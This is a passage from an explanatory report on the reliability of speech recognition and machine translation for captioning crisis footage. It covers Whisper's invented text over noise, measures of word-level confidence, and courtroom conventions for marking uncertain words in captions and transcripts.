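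Whisper's training also shaped the text it invents. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet without checking the data by hand, and *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that stretches of silence, noise or music could be paired with arbitrary text. The most common inventions include "thanks for watching" and credits for volunteer subtitlers, which suggests that much of this text came from online videos.

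Whisper has a filter for sentences invented during silence. It discards a segment if the model assigns a low probability both to the presence of speech and to the words in the transcript. Invented sentences often pass because the model assigns a high probability to both.

A 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues made the problem widely known. As Zolkepli recounts, they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from a research collection on aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of those inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they introduced violence or implied a false authority. About four transcripts in a thousand therefore contained harmful inventions. Invented text was more common in transcripts of speakers who paused for longer.

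*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings with no speech, whereas the earlier clips contained speech with gaps. The researchers collected 301,317 files of noises, natural sounds and silence, after removing voices and music, and Whisper produced text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%. When they cut or repeated 200 of the sounds to a fixed length, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. It could also produce different sentences from the same sound at different lengths.

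Other studies of the same model report very different rates, partly because they count differently. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) counted any output and reported a rate of 99.97% on 8,732 clips of city sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reported 76% on the same collection after discarding clips that Whisper rated as probably containing no speech. Zolkepli found that the model produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room noise and 97.0% of 600 music clips, but produced some output for every clip, even if only a full stop.

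*NAVIR* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for robots, lists gunshots and sirens among the city sounds. Gunfire was therefore part of these tests, but none of the studies gives a separate rate for it. Most of the text was trivial. Wang and colleagues found that 55% of the clips were transcribed as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens (the words or word fragments a model writes). A different type of recogniser, which labels each slice of sound instead of composing a sentence, produced text for only 13.5% of the clips.

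### What the repairs cost

A recogniser that never outputs text would pass every test on silence, so each repair also needs to be tested on real speech. The table's results are all for Whisper large-v3. The studies used different collections of noise, so the repairs can't be ranked by the middle column.

| Repair | Speechless clips that produce text | Effect on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain three small parts of the model on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.5% | English word errors 2.1% → 2.2% |
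| Retrain on noise and on spoken versions of common inventions (Zolkepli) | Room noise 61.9% → 2.4%; other real recordings 99.9% → 47.8% | English word errors 3.5% → 4.1%; average character errors in 58 languages 30.5% → 39.8% |
| Adjust the model's internal signals as it listens (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.9% → 27.3% | English word errors 2.1% → 3.7%; Chinese character errors 9.3% → 59.9% |
| Adjust them as it writes, only when silence seems likely (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 47.2% → 4.1% | English word errors 4.1% → 6.2%; 2.9% of speech clips rejected |
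| The same, on every clip | 47.2% → 0.9% | English word errors 4.1% → 13.0%; 10.5% of speech clips rejected |
| Put a separate speech detector in front, as tested in the same study | 47.2% → 5.2% | English word errors 4.1% → 2.7%; no speech clips rejected |

The English speech in the last column comes from audiobooks, which are very different from crisis footage. The Chinese result is the more useful warning. A repair that seemed to do little harm in English ruined the results in Chinese, probably because the tool for adjusting the signals had not been trained on Chinese speech. None of these studies reports the effect on Arabic dialects, so a builder who uses one of the repairs on Arabic videos can't tell from them how much harm it will do.

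Zolkepli shows how a model that rarely writes words on noise can mislead its buyer. A version of Whisper retrained for Malay had learned to write less without learning to tell speech from noise. It wrote words on only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, against 80.7% for the Whisper model it was built on, but it recovered just 41% of short spoken phrases, against 68%. It also returned nothing for 58% of clips containing repeated speech, which matters because people shouting a warning tend to repeat it.

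His own fix trains the model to distinguish invented phrases from real ones. He collected phrases that Whisper often invents, used software to speak them aloud, and trained the model on these clips together with noise. The training data therefore included both clips where "thank you for watching" was right and clips where it was wrong. In 33 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether they included the spoken phrases, adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of real phrases in 32.

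The plain speech detector does surprisingly well in the table. Barański and colleagues also found it effective. They added noise before or after short English recordings, which pushed Whisper's word error rate to 105%. A good detector brought it down to 8.0%, and a filter for known invented phrases took it to 6.5%, but their weaker detector only got it to 68%. The recordings were also of people reading sentences aloud, whose speech is easy to detect. These tests don't show how many faint or distant voices a detector would delete from a street recording.

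Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest that a system can keep a suspect segment and flag it for another transcription or for a person to check, instead of deleting it. For contested footage, flagging is the better use of all these methods, because checking a wrongly flagged sentence takes only a minute of listening.

### Errors that readers notice and errors they miss

Whisper transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". A reader would easily spot the first error but could mistake the second for a bystander's warning.

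Both kinds of error can occur in one line. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in 4 of 16 transcripts of whole conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence containing a nonsense word, followed by "My wife, whom I loved so much." A reader would notice the nonsense word, but the words about a wife fit the mood of the interview and would be easy to quote.

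Wang and colleagues argue that text invented over noise is harder to catch than a mistake within speech, because the reader can't tell whether the whole passage is real. For example, "I'm sorry" and "oh my god" are among the ten inventions that Barański and colleagues found most often, and people filming the aftermath of a strike say both. Their phrase filter keeps such expressions because removing them would also delete real speech, so the only way to tell whether anyone spoke is to listen to the recording.

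The word error rate gives most weight to errors that readers would catch anyway. In one of Zolkepli's tests, the 1% of clips in which the Malay model got stuck repeating itself accounted for 27 percentage points of a 61% error rate. In the October 2026 comparison, cutting long repetitions to ten copies lowered Google's rate from 20.0% to 16.1%. A missing "don't" can reverse a warning but adds only one word to the error count, so a developer can lower the rate by reducing repetition without fixing reversed warnings.

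Translation may make this worse, because viewers see the English rather than the Arabic transcript, and a language model can produce a smooth sentence from a damaged transcript. None of these studies measured how often this hides errors that readers would otherwise notice.

### What the tests leave out

The biggest gap is in tests that combine Arabic dialects with noise. Researchers have tested each, but none of the studies above mixes gunfire, sirens or generator noise into dialect speech at measured levels. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) shows that such tests are feasible, as it used sirens, bangs and booms in work on Sundanese and Javanese, two languages of Indonesia. Zolkepli mixed noise into speech and got a word error rate of 34.5%, but he points out that adding noise afterwards misses the way people change their voices to be heard over it. None of these studies measured shouting, crying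 or several people talking at once as separate conditions.

There is also the least evidence about the newest systems. Khaled and colleagues tested the October 2026 services only on clips that contain speech, so their results don't show what those services write for silence or an explosion. The clips include no Palestinian, Iraqi, Yemeni or Sudanese speech. Alexandria has no audio and the recognition tests have no English, so none of these studies measures how often English captions preserve a Yemeni speaker's meaning.

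## How to estimate whether a word or sentence is right

An error rate describes a whole set of recordings, so an editor can't use it to decide which of the 13 words in the balcony caption to check. New footage also comes without a human translation to compare the caption with. The system therefore has to estimate which words are probably wrong. It can use five signals: the probability the model gave each word, the entropy of the model's distribution over possible words, disagreement among repeated translations, the output of a separate quality estimation model, and the confidence rating the model generates when prompted for one. These signals usually do better than chance, but each misses many errors.

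### How researchers score a signal

To test a signal, researchers need captions in which people have already marked the errors. Suppose a speaker says "The drone hit the school again", and the caption reads "The dungeon hit the clinic again" because noise hid the word "school" and the system filled in a likely one. The system gives these confidence scores:

| Word | The | dungeon | hit | the | clinic | again |
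|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Correct? | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

A program that flags every word below 0.82 will flag "dungeon", "hit" and "again". Precision is the share of flagged words that are wrong, here one in three, or 33%. Recall is the share of wrong words that the program flags, here one in two, or 50%. The F1 score combines them:

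F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In this case F1 is 0.40. An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it depends on how common errors are. A program that flags words at random, as often as errors occur, scores about 0.01 when 1% of words are wrong and about 0.24 when 24% are. An F1 of 0.2 is therefore far better than random flagging in the first case but slightly worse in the second.

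AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong word has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right word, with ties counting as half. It doesn't depend on a threshold. The example has two wrong words and four right ones, which makes eight pairs. "Dungeon" scores lower than all four right words, but "clinic" scores lower only than the first "The". The wrong word therefore scores lower in five of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. Random scores would get 0.5 on average, and a perfect signal would get 1.

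Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The researcher sorts the words into groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over all groups of (words in group ÷ all words) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The three most confident words in the example have an average confidence of 0.90, but only two are right, so confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.233. The other three average 0.70, and two are right, a gap of 0.033. Each group holds half the words, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.133.

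A signal can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Of the calibrated systems described earlier, the one that gave every caption 70% has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5. The one that gave some captions 90% and the rest 40% also has an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.79. An editor deciding what to check first needs a signal with a high AUROC, while a viewer who reads "90% confident" on the screen needs one with a low ECE.

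### Word probability and entropy

A translation model writes its output token by token. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the source text and the tokens it has already written. The simplest signal of whether a word is right is the probability of the token the model chose.

Good synonyms lower this probability even when the chosen word is correct. If the model gives "hit" 45%, "struck" 40% and everything else 15%, the caption's "hit" looks about as likely to be wrong as right, although at least 85% of the probability is on correct words. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) explains that the probability measures how certain the model is among competing wordings, not whether the chosen wording is valid.

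The opposite failure is more dangerous. A word that fits its surroundings gets a high probability even if the speaker said something else, as "Go out" did in the balcony clip.

Once a model has written the first token of a wrong word, it can give the remaining tokens high probabilities. Marashian and colleagues describe a model that translated a line in mock-old English, "Plougheth mine feeldes", into Russian as "My fields are being irrigated". The Russian word for "irrigated" took four tokens, with probabilities of 17%, 93%, 91% and 89%. Averaging these gives the wrong word a score of 73%, while multiplying them gives 13%, so a builder who wants one score per word should multiply. But the first token of the sentence, which was correct, had a probability of only 9%, so any threshold that catches "irrigated" also flags that token.

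Entropy takes account of all the alternatives as well as the chosen token:

entropy = − sum over all tokens of p × log₂ p

If the chosen token has 50% and a single rival has the other 50%, the entropy is 1 bit. If the other 50% is spread evenly over 50 rivals, the entropy is 3.8 bits. Entropy can therefore distinguish a choice between two words from uncertainty spread over many, even though the chosen token's probability is the same in both cases. But an even split between "hit" and "struck" has the same entropy as an even split between "clinic" and "school", although only the second matters to a reader. Entropy is also low whenever the model gives a wrong word a probability close to 100%.

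*Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares signals of this kind in 12 translation directions. For Wikipedia texts translated from English into six languages, including Arabic, it reports average precision, which is precision averaged over the possible thresholds. Random flagging scored 0.34, because editors had changed about a third of the tokens. Token probability scored 0.43 and entropy 0.46. The best signal from inside the translation model, which scored 0.47, was how much each token's probability varied over ten runs with random parts of the model switched off. These signals beat chance by a small margin, and the extra runs add very little to entropy.

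### What a recogniser's scores catch in 1,000 words

Speech recognisers also give each word a confidence score. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) tested the scores of nine recognisers, including Whisper and services from Amazon, Google and IBM, on 90 three-minute English recordings.

Precision ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 and recall from 0.36 to 0.64. Roughly half the flags were false, and the flags missed roughly half the errors. These are best-case figures, because the researchers used the threshold that gave each transcript its highest F1, which they could find only by already knowing which words were wrong.

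The table turns the rates for three of the recognisers into counts for a transcript of 1,000 words.

| Recogniser | Errors | Errors flagged | Errors missed | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 50 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Whisper | 80 | 43 | 37 | 47 |
| Google | 240 | 120 | 120 | 173 |

An editor who checks only the words Whisper flags has to listen to 90 words, finds 43 errors and leaves 37 in the text. Google's row is a better guide to crisis footage, because its 24% error rate here is close to what the best commercial services now get on Syrian Arabic. An editor working on such footage would have to check nearly 300 words and would still miss half the errors.

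The counts overstate how well confidence scores catch errors, because they include only errors that have a score. When a recogniser leaves a word out, there is nothing to score, so Kuhn and colleagues had to exclude 7,489 omitted words from their analysis. If the recogniser drops "don't" from "don't go out", the remaining words may all have high confidence, and no threshold will flag the omission.

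These counts look much worse than Whisper's AUROC of 0.83, which means that a wrong word scored lower than a right one about five times in six. Right words outnumbered wrong ones by more than ten to one, so even a small share of low-scoring right words produced as many false flags as true ones. The recognisers were also overconfident. Google's average confidence was 94%, but its error rate was 24%. Developers can correct inflated probabilities with temperature scaling, which flattens them without changing which word the model ranks first.

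Average confidence over a whole transcript was more useful. Transcripts with lower averages tended to have more errors, with correlations between −0.42 and −0.88 depending on the recogniser. A newsroom with 50 videos could use the averages to decide which ones a native speaker should check first, even if the scores for single words are poor.

Kuhn and colleagues also tested whether the flags help people. They asked 36 German-speaking students and researchers to correct Whisper transcripts in which about 6% of the words were wrong. Each participant corrected one transcript with no highlighting, one with about 4% of the words underlined, and one with 13% to 21% underlined. On average they removed 47%, 48% and 45% of the errors, differences that could be due to chance, although with sparse underlining they were more likely to edit underlined words than other words. Of the 16 participants who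 commented on the highlighting, ten found it irritating and seven said they ignored it after a while.

Participants had to edit while the audio played and could not replay it. An investigator who can replay two seconds of a clip several times might benefit more from the same flags. The recordings were also in reasonably clear English and German, and Kuhn and colleagues expect the scores to be less reliable in harder conditions.

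### Repeated translations, grouped by meaning

Translating the same sentence many times can solve the problem with synonyms. The model picks words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, so the translations differ where the probability is spread over several words. A second model then groups translations that have the same meaning. Applying the entropy formula to the share of translations in each group gives the semantic entropy.

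If five of ten translations are "Don't go out" and five are "Stay inside", the entropy of the wordings is 1 bit, but the semantic entropy is 0 because both give the same warning. If three are "Don't go out", three are "Stay inside" and four are "Go out", the translations form two groups by meaning, with 60% and 40% of the total, and the semantic entropy is 0.97 bits. An editor can also read the groups to see the rival meanings, which no score for a single word shows.

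The method only detects uncertainty in the steps it repeats. If the speech recogniser has wrongly transcribed a phrase as "go out", ten translations of that transcript will all have the same wrong meaning. A system that chains recognition and translation therefore has to repeat the recognition too, or translate several of the recogniser's best transcripts.

The grouping can also go wrong. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* that the models researchers usually use to compare sentences handled small but important differences badly, such as the one between "fully enclosed space" and "all enclosed space". They had GPT-4.1 judge 200,000 pairs of translations and trained a smaller model on its answers. Someone building a system for Arabic captions would need to check that the comparison model distinguishes "they hit the clinic"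 from "they hit near the clinic".

### Doubt in the source and doubt in the model

A translation may be uncertain because the sentence has two meanings or because the model handles the language poorly. If the sentence has two meanings, the caption should give both, but if the model is the problem, the translation needs a better model or a native speaker.

Mo and colleagues studied the difference with 2,414 short, ambiguous Chinese sentences and phrases and 3,298 similar but unambiguous ones. They sampled 50 English translations of each from each of 11 versions of Qwen, a family of language models from China. Some were base models, trained only to continue text. The others were further trained to follow instructions, like the models in most commercial products.

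One phrase combines the words for "protect", "owner" and "cat". It can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat". The table shows how often each model gave each reading. Where the two percentages don't add up to 100%, the remaining translations were poor or different.

| Model | Base: the cat protects | Base: protect the cat | Instruction-trained: the cat protects | Instruction-trained: protect the cat |
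|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 46% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40% | 42% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4% | 86% | 0% | 100% |

Each instruction-trained model has a semantic entropy of 0 for this phrase, so it looks completely certain. But two of the models always give one reading, and the other two always give the other. The Chinese phrase is ambiguous, but the further training removed that ambiguity from each model's output. Pooling the 200 translations from the four models reveals it again, as an even split with an entropy of 1 bit. A builder can do the same check by running two or three different models and comparing the meanings of their translations.

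Comparing models doesn't always show whether a translation is right. One phrase, for example, can mean either that the weak are protected or that they protect someone. None of 400 translations from eight models used the second reading, because people write about protecting the weak far more often. Translations of crisis footage may miss a rare sense in the same way, even if the speaker meant it.

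Semantic entropy was higher on average for the ambiguous sentences in all 11 models, but the gap was modest. For the base version of Qwen3-14B, it was 1.20 for ambiguous sentences and 0.98 for unambiguous ones. For the instruction-trained version, it was 0.31 and 0.24. Most of the disagreement among the base model's translations therefore did not come from ambiguity in the source. A threshold chosen for one model is also useless for another, since the base model's translations varied more on unambiguous sentences than the instruction-trained model's did on ambiguous ones.

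Asking a model directly whether a sentence is ambiguous did not work well either. Twelve models answered correctly between 43% and 63% of the time, and only two beat the 58% that a program would get by always answering "no". Step-by-step reasoning usually made the answers more balanced. But a model sometimes worked out both readings, decided that one was more natural and then answered that the sentence was unambiguous. A caption that relied on this answer would leave out the other reading, which the viewer needs.

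*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman et al., 2026) argues against using disagreement among outputs to detect ambiguity, because it mixes ambiguity in the source with the model's own ignorance. A model that doesn't know *zenana* might translate it as "dungeon", "buzzing" and "mosquito" in three attempts. The word would then look ambiguous, even though the speaker's neighbours would understand it. Ignorance can also hide ambiguity, when a model gives the same output for two different meanings.

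Nahum and colleagues instead have a model list the possible interpretations of the input, merge those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the rest, without producing any answers. On three sets of ambiguous and unambiguous questions, this raised the average AUROC from 0.61 to 0.63 and used between a quarter and a twenty-sixth of the output tokens. But 0.63 is still not far above chance (0.5), and they did not test translation. For now, software can suggest that a line has a second reading but can't rule one out.

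### A separate model that looks for errors

A quality estimation model reads the source text and the translation and marks the parts of the translation that look wrong. It doesn't need the translation model's probabilities, so it can check a commercial service that doesn't reveal them. It also isn't tied to the translation model's choice of words.

XCOMET is a widely used model of this kind, trained on errors that people had marked. When Sarti and colleagues ran it on English–Italian translations, 51% to 60% of its flags were right, but it found only 26% to 32% of the tokens that editors had changed. An editor who relied on its flags alone would miss more than two thirds of those tokens. Replacing its yes-or-no marks with the probabilities behind them improved the results. On the Wikipedia texts, this raised the larger version's average precision from 0.43 to 0.56, higher than that of any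 signal from inside the translation model.

The largest comparison, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), is less encouraging. It covers 16 language pairs and scores systems by the overlap, in characters, between the text they marked and the text human annotators marked. The best system had an average F1 of 13.5%, while a second human annotator scored 47.5%. Some of the systems also had a human translation to compare with, which captions of new footage don't have.

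For translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, the systems scored between 4.6% and 20.6%, while the second annotator scored 78%. The annotators agreed so well because many translations were entirely in the wrong dialect, so both marked everything, but the systems mostly missed the problem. Captions for foreign viewers are translated in the other direction, into English, but a checker that misses the wrong dialect in a translation may also fail to recognise a dialect in the source. Lavie and colleagues also note that automatic evaluators tend to accept fluent text that has little to do with the source. Readers make the same mistake, so a checker may well approve the captions most likely to mislead them.

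The low scores partly reflect disagreement among people. The second annotator's F1 was about 12% for translations into Chinese and Japanese. Sarti and colleagues likewise found that six professional editors agreed with one another about which words to change at an average F1 of 0.41, so no signal can match all of them.

Newer general-purpose language models seem to do much better only when researchers count matches leniently. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four of these models mark errors in English–German and Chinese–English translations. The models' F1 was between 0.39 and 0.44, compared with 0.51 between human annotators. This measure counts a match if the two marked passages share even one character. On a stricter measure based on how many characters they share, the models scored 0.27 to 0.39 and the human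 annotators 0.43.

*Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza, 2026) shows that the lenient measure rewards vague flags. Adding extra characters to both sides of each flag raised the score, although it made the flags less precise. Rankings also depend on how the scores are averaged. One of 13 checkers came last when Perrella and colleagues pooled all the errors with a fixed scoring rule, and first when they scored each translation separately and averaged the results. The second method can favour checkers that flag little, because a checker that flags nothing gets full marks on every translation without errors. A buyer should ask a supplier for the scoring rule along with the score.

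The language models were better at finding major errors than minor ones. Almaghout and colleagues report an F1 of 0.31 to 0.43 for major errors, compared with 0.45 between human annotators, and 0.12 to 0.17 for minor errors, compared with 0.33. None of the four models matched the annotators on any passage left untranslated. For at least 80% of the errors, the character positions the models gave didn't match the words they quoted, so the researchers searched for the quoted words instead. A caption tool that relied on those positions would usually highlight the wrong words.

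An easier task is to identify text that needs no checking. WMT (2026), the annual machine translation conference that ran the 2025 contest, has introduced a task for detecting segments without errors. For an editor with one hour, a reliable list of safe captions would be as useful as a list of suspect ones. People also find it hard to identify error-free text, at least in long texts. In Almaghout and colleagues' tests, annotators agreed on which passages were free of errors at an F1 of only 0.10, mostly because they disagreed about trivial flaws. Annotators should agree more often if the captions are short and a rule tells them to ignore style.

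### Asking the model how sure it is

Asking a language model how confident it is requires no special access, but the answer is text the model generates, not a measurement of its internal probabilities.

Marashian and colleagues tested five ways of asking a model how sure it was of its own translation. The model either listed the passages it was unsure about or rated each word or each token, using a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". They asked in a new prompt that did not reveal that the translation was the model's own. They tested two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, on 534 English sentences, each translated into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian.

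Across all methods, F1 ranged from 0.02 to 0.23. Aya23's token probability on Japanese scored lowest, and stated confidence scored between 0.05 and 0.23. The task was hard because errors were rare, and random flagging scored only between 0.01 and 0.11. Still, even the best method missed many errors or raised many false alarms. AUROC, which doesn't depend on how rare errors are, was between 0.51 and 0.68.

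No way of asking was best for both models. Labels for each word gave Llama3-70B its highest average F1 (0.17) but gave Aya23 its lowest (0.10), apart from random flagging. Labels were better calibrated than numbers, with an average ECE for words of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.24 to 0.26. The numbers were also less exact than they looked, since every one was a multiple of 0.1, and 97% of those Aya23 gave for words were multiples of 0.2. Llama3-70B's translations were right more often than its answers implied, whereas recognisers tend to be overconfident, so a builder can't apply the same correction to both.

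Stated confidence was almost unrelated to internal confidence, with correlations from −0.14 to 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In the example of the Russian fields, the model correctly rated the three correct tokens "very certain" and all four pieces of the mistranslation "irrigated" "very uncertain", while its probabilities had flagged a correct token and missed three wrong ones. Over the whole test, however, neither signal was clearly better. Because both signals are weak and they rarely agree, combining them might catch more errors than using either alone, which would be worth testing on captions.

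Asking about each word also took roughly 6,000 to 13,000 prompt tokens for a typical translation, while asking for one list of suspected errors took 120 to 210. The list included a large share of the errors along with many correct words, so it suits a first pass before a person checks.

Much stronger models have come out since 2024, but they are not automatically better at stating confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models 200 questions and had them state how sure they were. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones. Several did worse than a calibrated guesser despite reasonable accuracy. Two beat the human tester, so good calibration is possible. The questions were multiple-choice and did not involve translation. Neither study trained the models to state their confidence.

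### From single words to a whole caption

Viewers act on claims, such as "the drone is back" or "they hit the clinic", rather than on single words, and the claims in one caption may differ in reliability. A single score for the whole caption hides these differences, while scoring every word produces scores for words like "the" and "is", which don't help viewers.

*SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence for spans, which are stretches of text that each carry one piece of information. For example, a single score would rate the sentence "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901" as moderately doubtful. The span method gives "Polish physicist" and "the Nobel Prize" low uncertainty and "1901" high uncertainty; the correct year is 1903. A small add-on uses the language model's internal signals to find and score the spans in a single pass, 10 to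 20 times faster than sampling many answers. Its AUROC was 0.908 to 0.944 on five language models.

That is far above the figures for translation, but it measures something easier. Zhang and colleagues trained and tested the add-on with labels that record how often the model's other answers failed to support a claim. If a model repeats the same error every time, the label marks that error as certain. The instruction-trained models that always gave one reading of the phrase about the cat would pass this test perfectly. The method has not been tested on translation, but scoring claims instead of words suits captions well.

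Small risks of error in single words also add up over a sentence. If each word has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all ten words in a sentence are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. At 99% per word it is about 90%, and at 90% per word only about 35%. A program that averages the ten word scores will report 95% for a sentence that has about a 60% chance of being fully right.

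Errors are not independent. A burst of gunfire can ruin five words in a row and leave the next three sentences untouched, so more sentences are correct than multiplying the word probabilities suggests. Whatever the pattern of errors, a ten-word sentence with a 5% risk on each word has between a 50% and a 95% chance of being fully right. Many of the errors will also be harmless. Counting correct sentences in a test gives the true figure, which can't be calculated from the word scores.

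The risks multiply again between recognition and translation:

chance the caption is right ≈ chance the transcript is right × chance the translation is right, given a correct transcript

If speech recognition has a 95% chance of getting each word right and translation has a 98% chance, a ten-word sentence has a 60% chance of a perfect transcript and an 82% chance of a perfect translation of that transcript. The chance that both are perfect is 49%. This estimate of the final translation's accuracy is slightly too low, since a translation program sometimes repairs a misheard word, but the translation program's 82% alone would be much too high.

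By the same calculation, the caption "Go out" in the balcony clip has about a 40% chance of being right, however high a probability the translation program gives it. A system that translated all three transcripts and added up the probabilities of those with the same meaning would have written "Don't go out".

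## How to state doubt in a caption or transcript

When a system estimates a 60% chance that "don't go out" is right, it must convey that doubt to a viewer who has about three seconds to read the caption. It could print the percentage, add the rival reading in brackets or leave a gap. The best choice depends on where the doubt comes from. Viewers need to replay the sound if a word is drowned out, and to see the other name if a name is disputed.

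### How much room a caption has

The University of Melbourne's *Video Captioning Style Guide* allows two lines of 37 characters and a reading speed of three words a second. DCMP's *Captioning Key*, from an American programme that captions educational videos, limits each caption to six seconds on screen. It also includes labels in the word count, so a note such as "[horn over number]" takes about a second of reading time.

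At that speed, the woman's 13 words on the balcony take 4.3 seconds to read, so unless she pauses afterwards, a mark of doubt fits only if something else is cut. Digital Culture Network's *Digital subtitling Guidelines* (2024) list "perhaps" among the unnecessary words to remove. Cutting it is harmless in most films, but in a witness video it does the same damage as cutting "I think". A builder who adapts a subtitling guide for crisis footage should remove every word of doubt from its list of words to cut.

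Court transcripts include every "um" and half-finished word, unlike "cleaned-up" film captions, according to *From Roncando to the Record* (2026), an article published by the American Translators Association. A system for contested footage needs both a caption with a few short marks and a linked transcript with everything that doesn't fit.

### Matching the mark to the source of doubt

When noise covers a word and no reading stands out, the caption should show a gap. The *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting* from NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters and translators, tell transcribers to account for every sound and every long silence. Their sample transcript marks unintelligible speech with "[U/I]" and explains the abbreviation in a key. A caption has no room for a key, so it needs plain words. "[Horn covers two words]" is better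 than "[Unintelligible]", which can suggest that the speaker was incoherent, because it names the cause and shows how much is missing.

If only two readings are left, the caption should give both equal prominence, as in "[Don't go out / Go out]". Leaving a gap throws away useful information, and printing only the likelier reading is risky. Fraser, in *Forensic Transcription*, explains that a suggested phrase strongly influences what people then hear in an unclear recording, so viewers who replay the clip to check a printed guess may just hear the guess. JPRS's *USSR Report Cybernetics, Computers and Automation Technology*, from an American government translation service, used a weaker convention, with unclear words in parentheses after a question mark. In the balcony clip, this would give "(?clinic)". Readers can see that the word is a guess, but not whether the alternative was "school" or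 "convoy".

A transcript should also give both readings when a clearly audible word has two senses. The Wisconsin Court System's *Best Practices for Recorded Evidence in a Non-English Language* (2026) includes a sample phone call in which one man tells another to bring "Burro/the donkey". *Burro* means "donkey", but here it may be somebody's nickname. NAJIT's sample contains almost the same call and prints only "Burro", so a reader without Spanish would not learn that the word could mean an animal.

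Translators have no settled rule for stating doubt in a caption or transcript. Lai (2023), in *Transcribing and translating forensic speech evidence containing foreign languages*, surveyed Australian interpreters and translators who work on covert recordings for the police. One respondent asked whether to seek more context when a meaning is unclear or to give the judge and jury all the likely meanings. Lai lists this among the questions that still need a professional protocol, along with when and how to write translator's notes.

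The second reading should come from the language, not from a theory about the speaker. Lai and Elkanovich's *Forensic transcription and translation* gives the example of a recording that mentions red and white buttons hidden under a bed. The translator should write "buttons" and leave it to the prosecution to argue that they were drugs. By the same rule, a caption should translate *batikh* as "watermelon" without adding "or bomb".

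Doubt about dialect affects the whole clip, so one label at the start, such as "Translated as Iraqi Arabic", is enough. That wording describes what the software did without making a claim about where the speaker comes from. Lai and Elkanovich write that police officers often ask translators to identify a speaker's dialect or region, although no guidance establishes whether translators should do so. Fraser cites a 1999 study in which even phonetics experts made a surprising number of errors when placing regional dialects without context.

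The label also helps an editor find the right person to check the translation. The Warnath Group's *Selecting, Vetting, and Preparing Interpreters for Human Trafficking Cases* advises that interpreters work only in dialects they have mastered, and suggests playing them a short recording first. If another dialect scored nearly as high and would change a word's meaning, that word needs its own mark, because the opening label doesn't show which line is affected.

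A pronoun with no clear referent should stay a pronoun. *Translated Transcripts From Covert Recordings Used for Evidence in Court* (Gilbert and Heydon, 2021) describes what can happen when translators replace it with a noun. Gilbert, a Vietnamese translator, attended drug trials in the Australian state of Victoria and compared the recordings played in court with the English transcripts. Translators frequently rendered the Vietnamese word *ấy*, which means "this", "it" or "that", as "thingy". One translator testified that colleagues routinely wrote "thingy" when they were unsure what the speakers were referring to. In one trial, a police officer testifying as an expert said that "thingy" meant heroin. Gilbert and Heydon consider that highly unlikely in the passage they analysed, and in another passage they found no Vietnamese word that "thingy" could have stood for.

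The transcript presented the translator's doubt as the speaker's own word. Writing "That [unclear what]" would have kept them separate. For every kind of doubt, the speaker's words go outside the brackets, and anything the translator or the software adds goes inside.

When a name is disputed, the caption should keep the one the speaker used and add the other in brackets at first mention, as NHK could have done with the Senkaku Islands. The linked transcript can give the name in its original script and explain which side uses which version.

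A name whose spelling is uncertain needs a different mark. NAJIT's sample has "Nolasveel [PH]", where PH stands for "phonetic". The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes collections of recorded speech, has transcribers put two carets (^^) before such a name so that someone can research it on a second pass. Viewers would not understand either mark, but "[spelling unsure]" is clear enough, and anyone looking for the village on a map will know to try other spellings.

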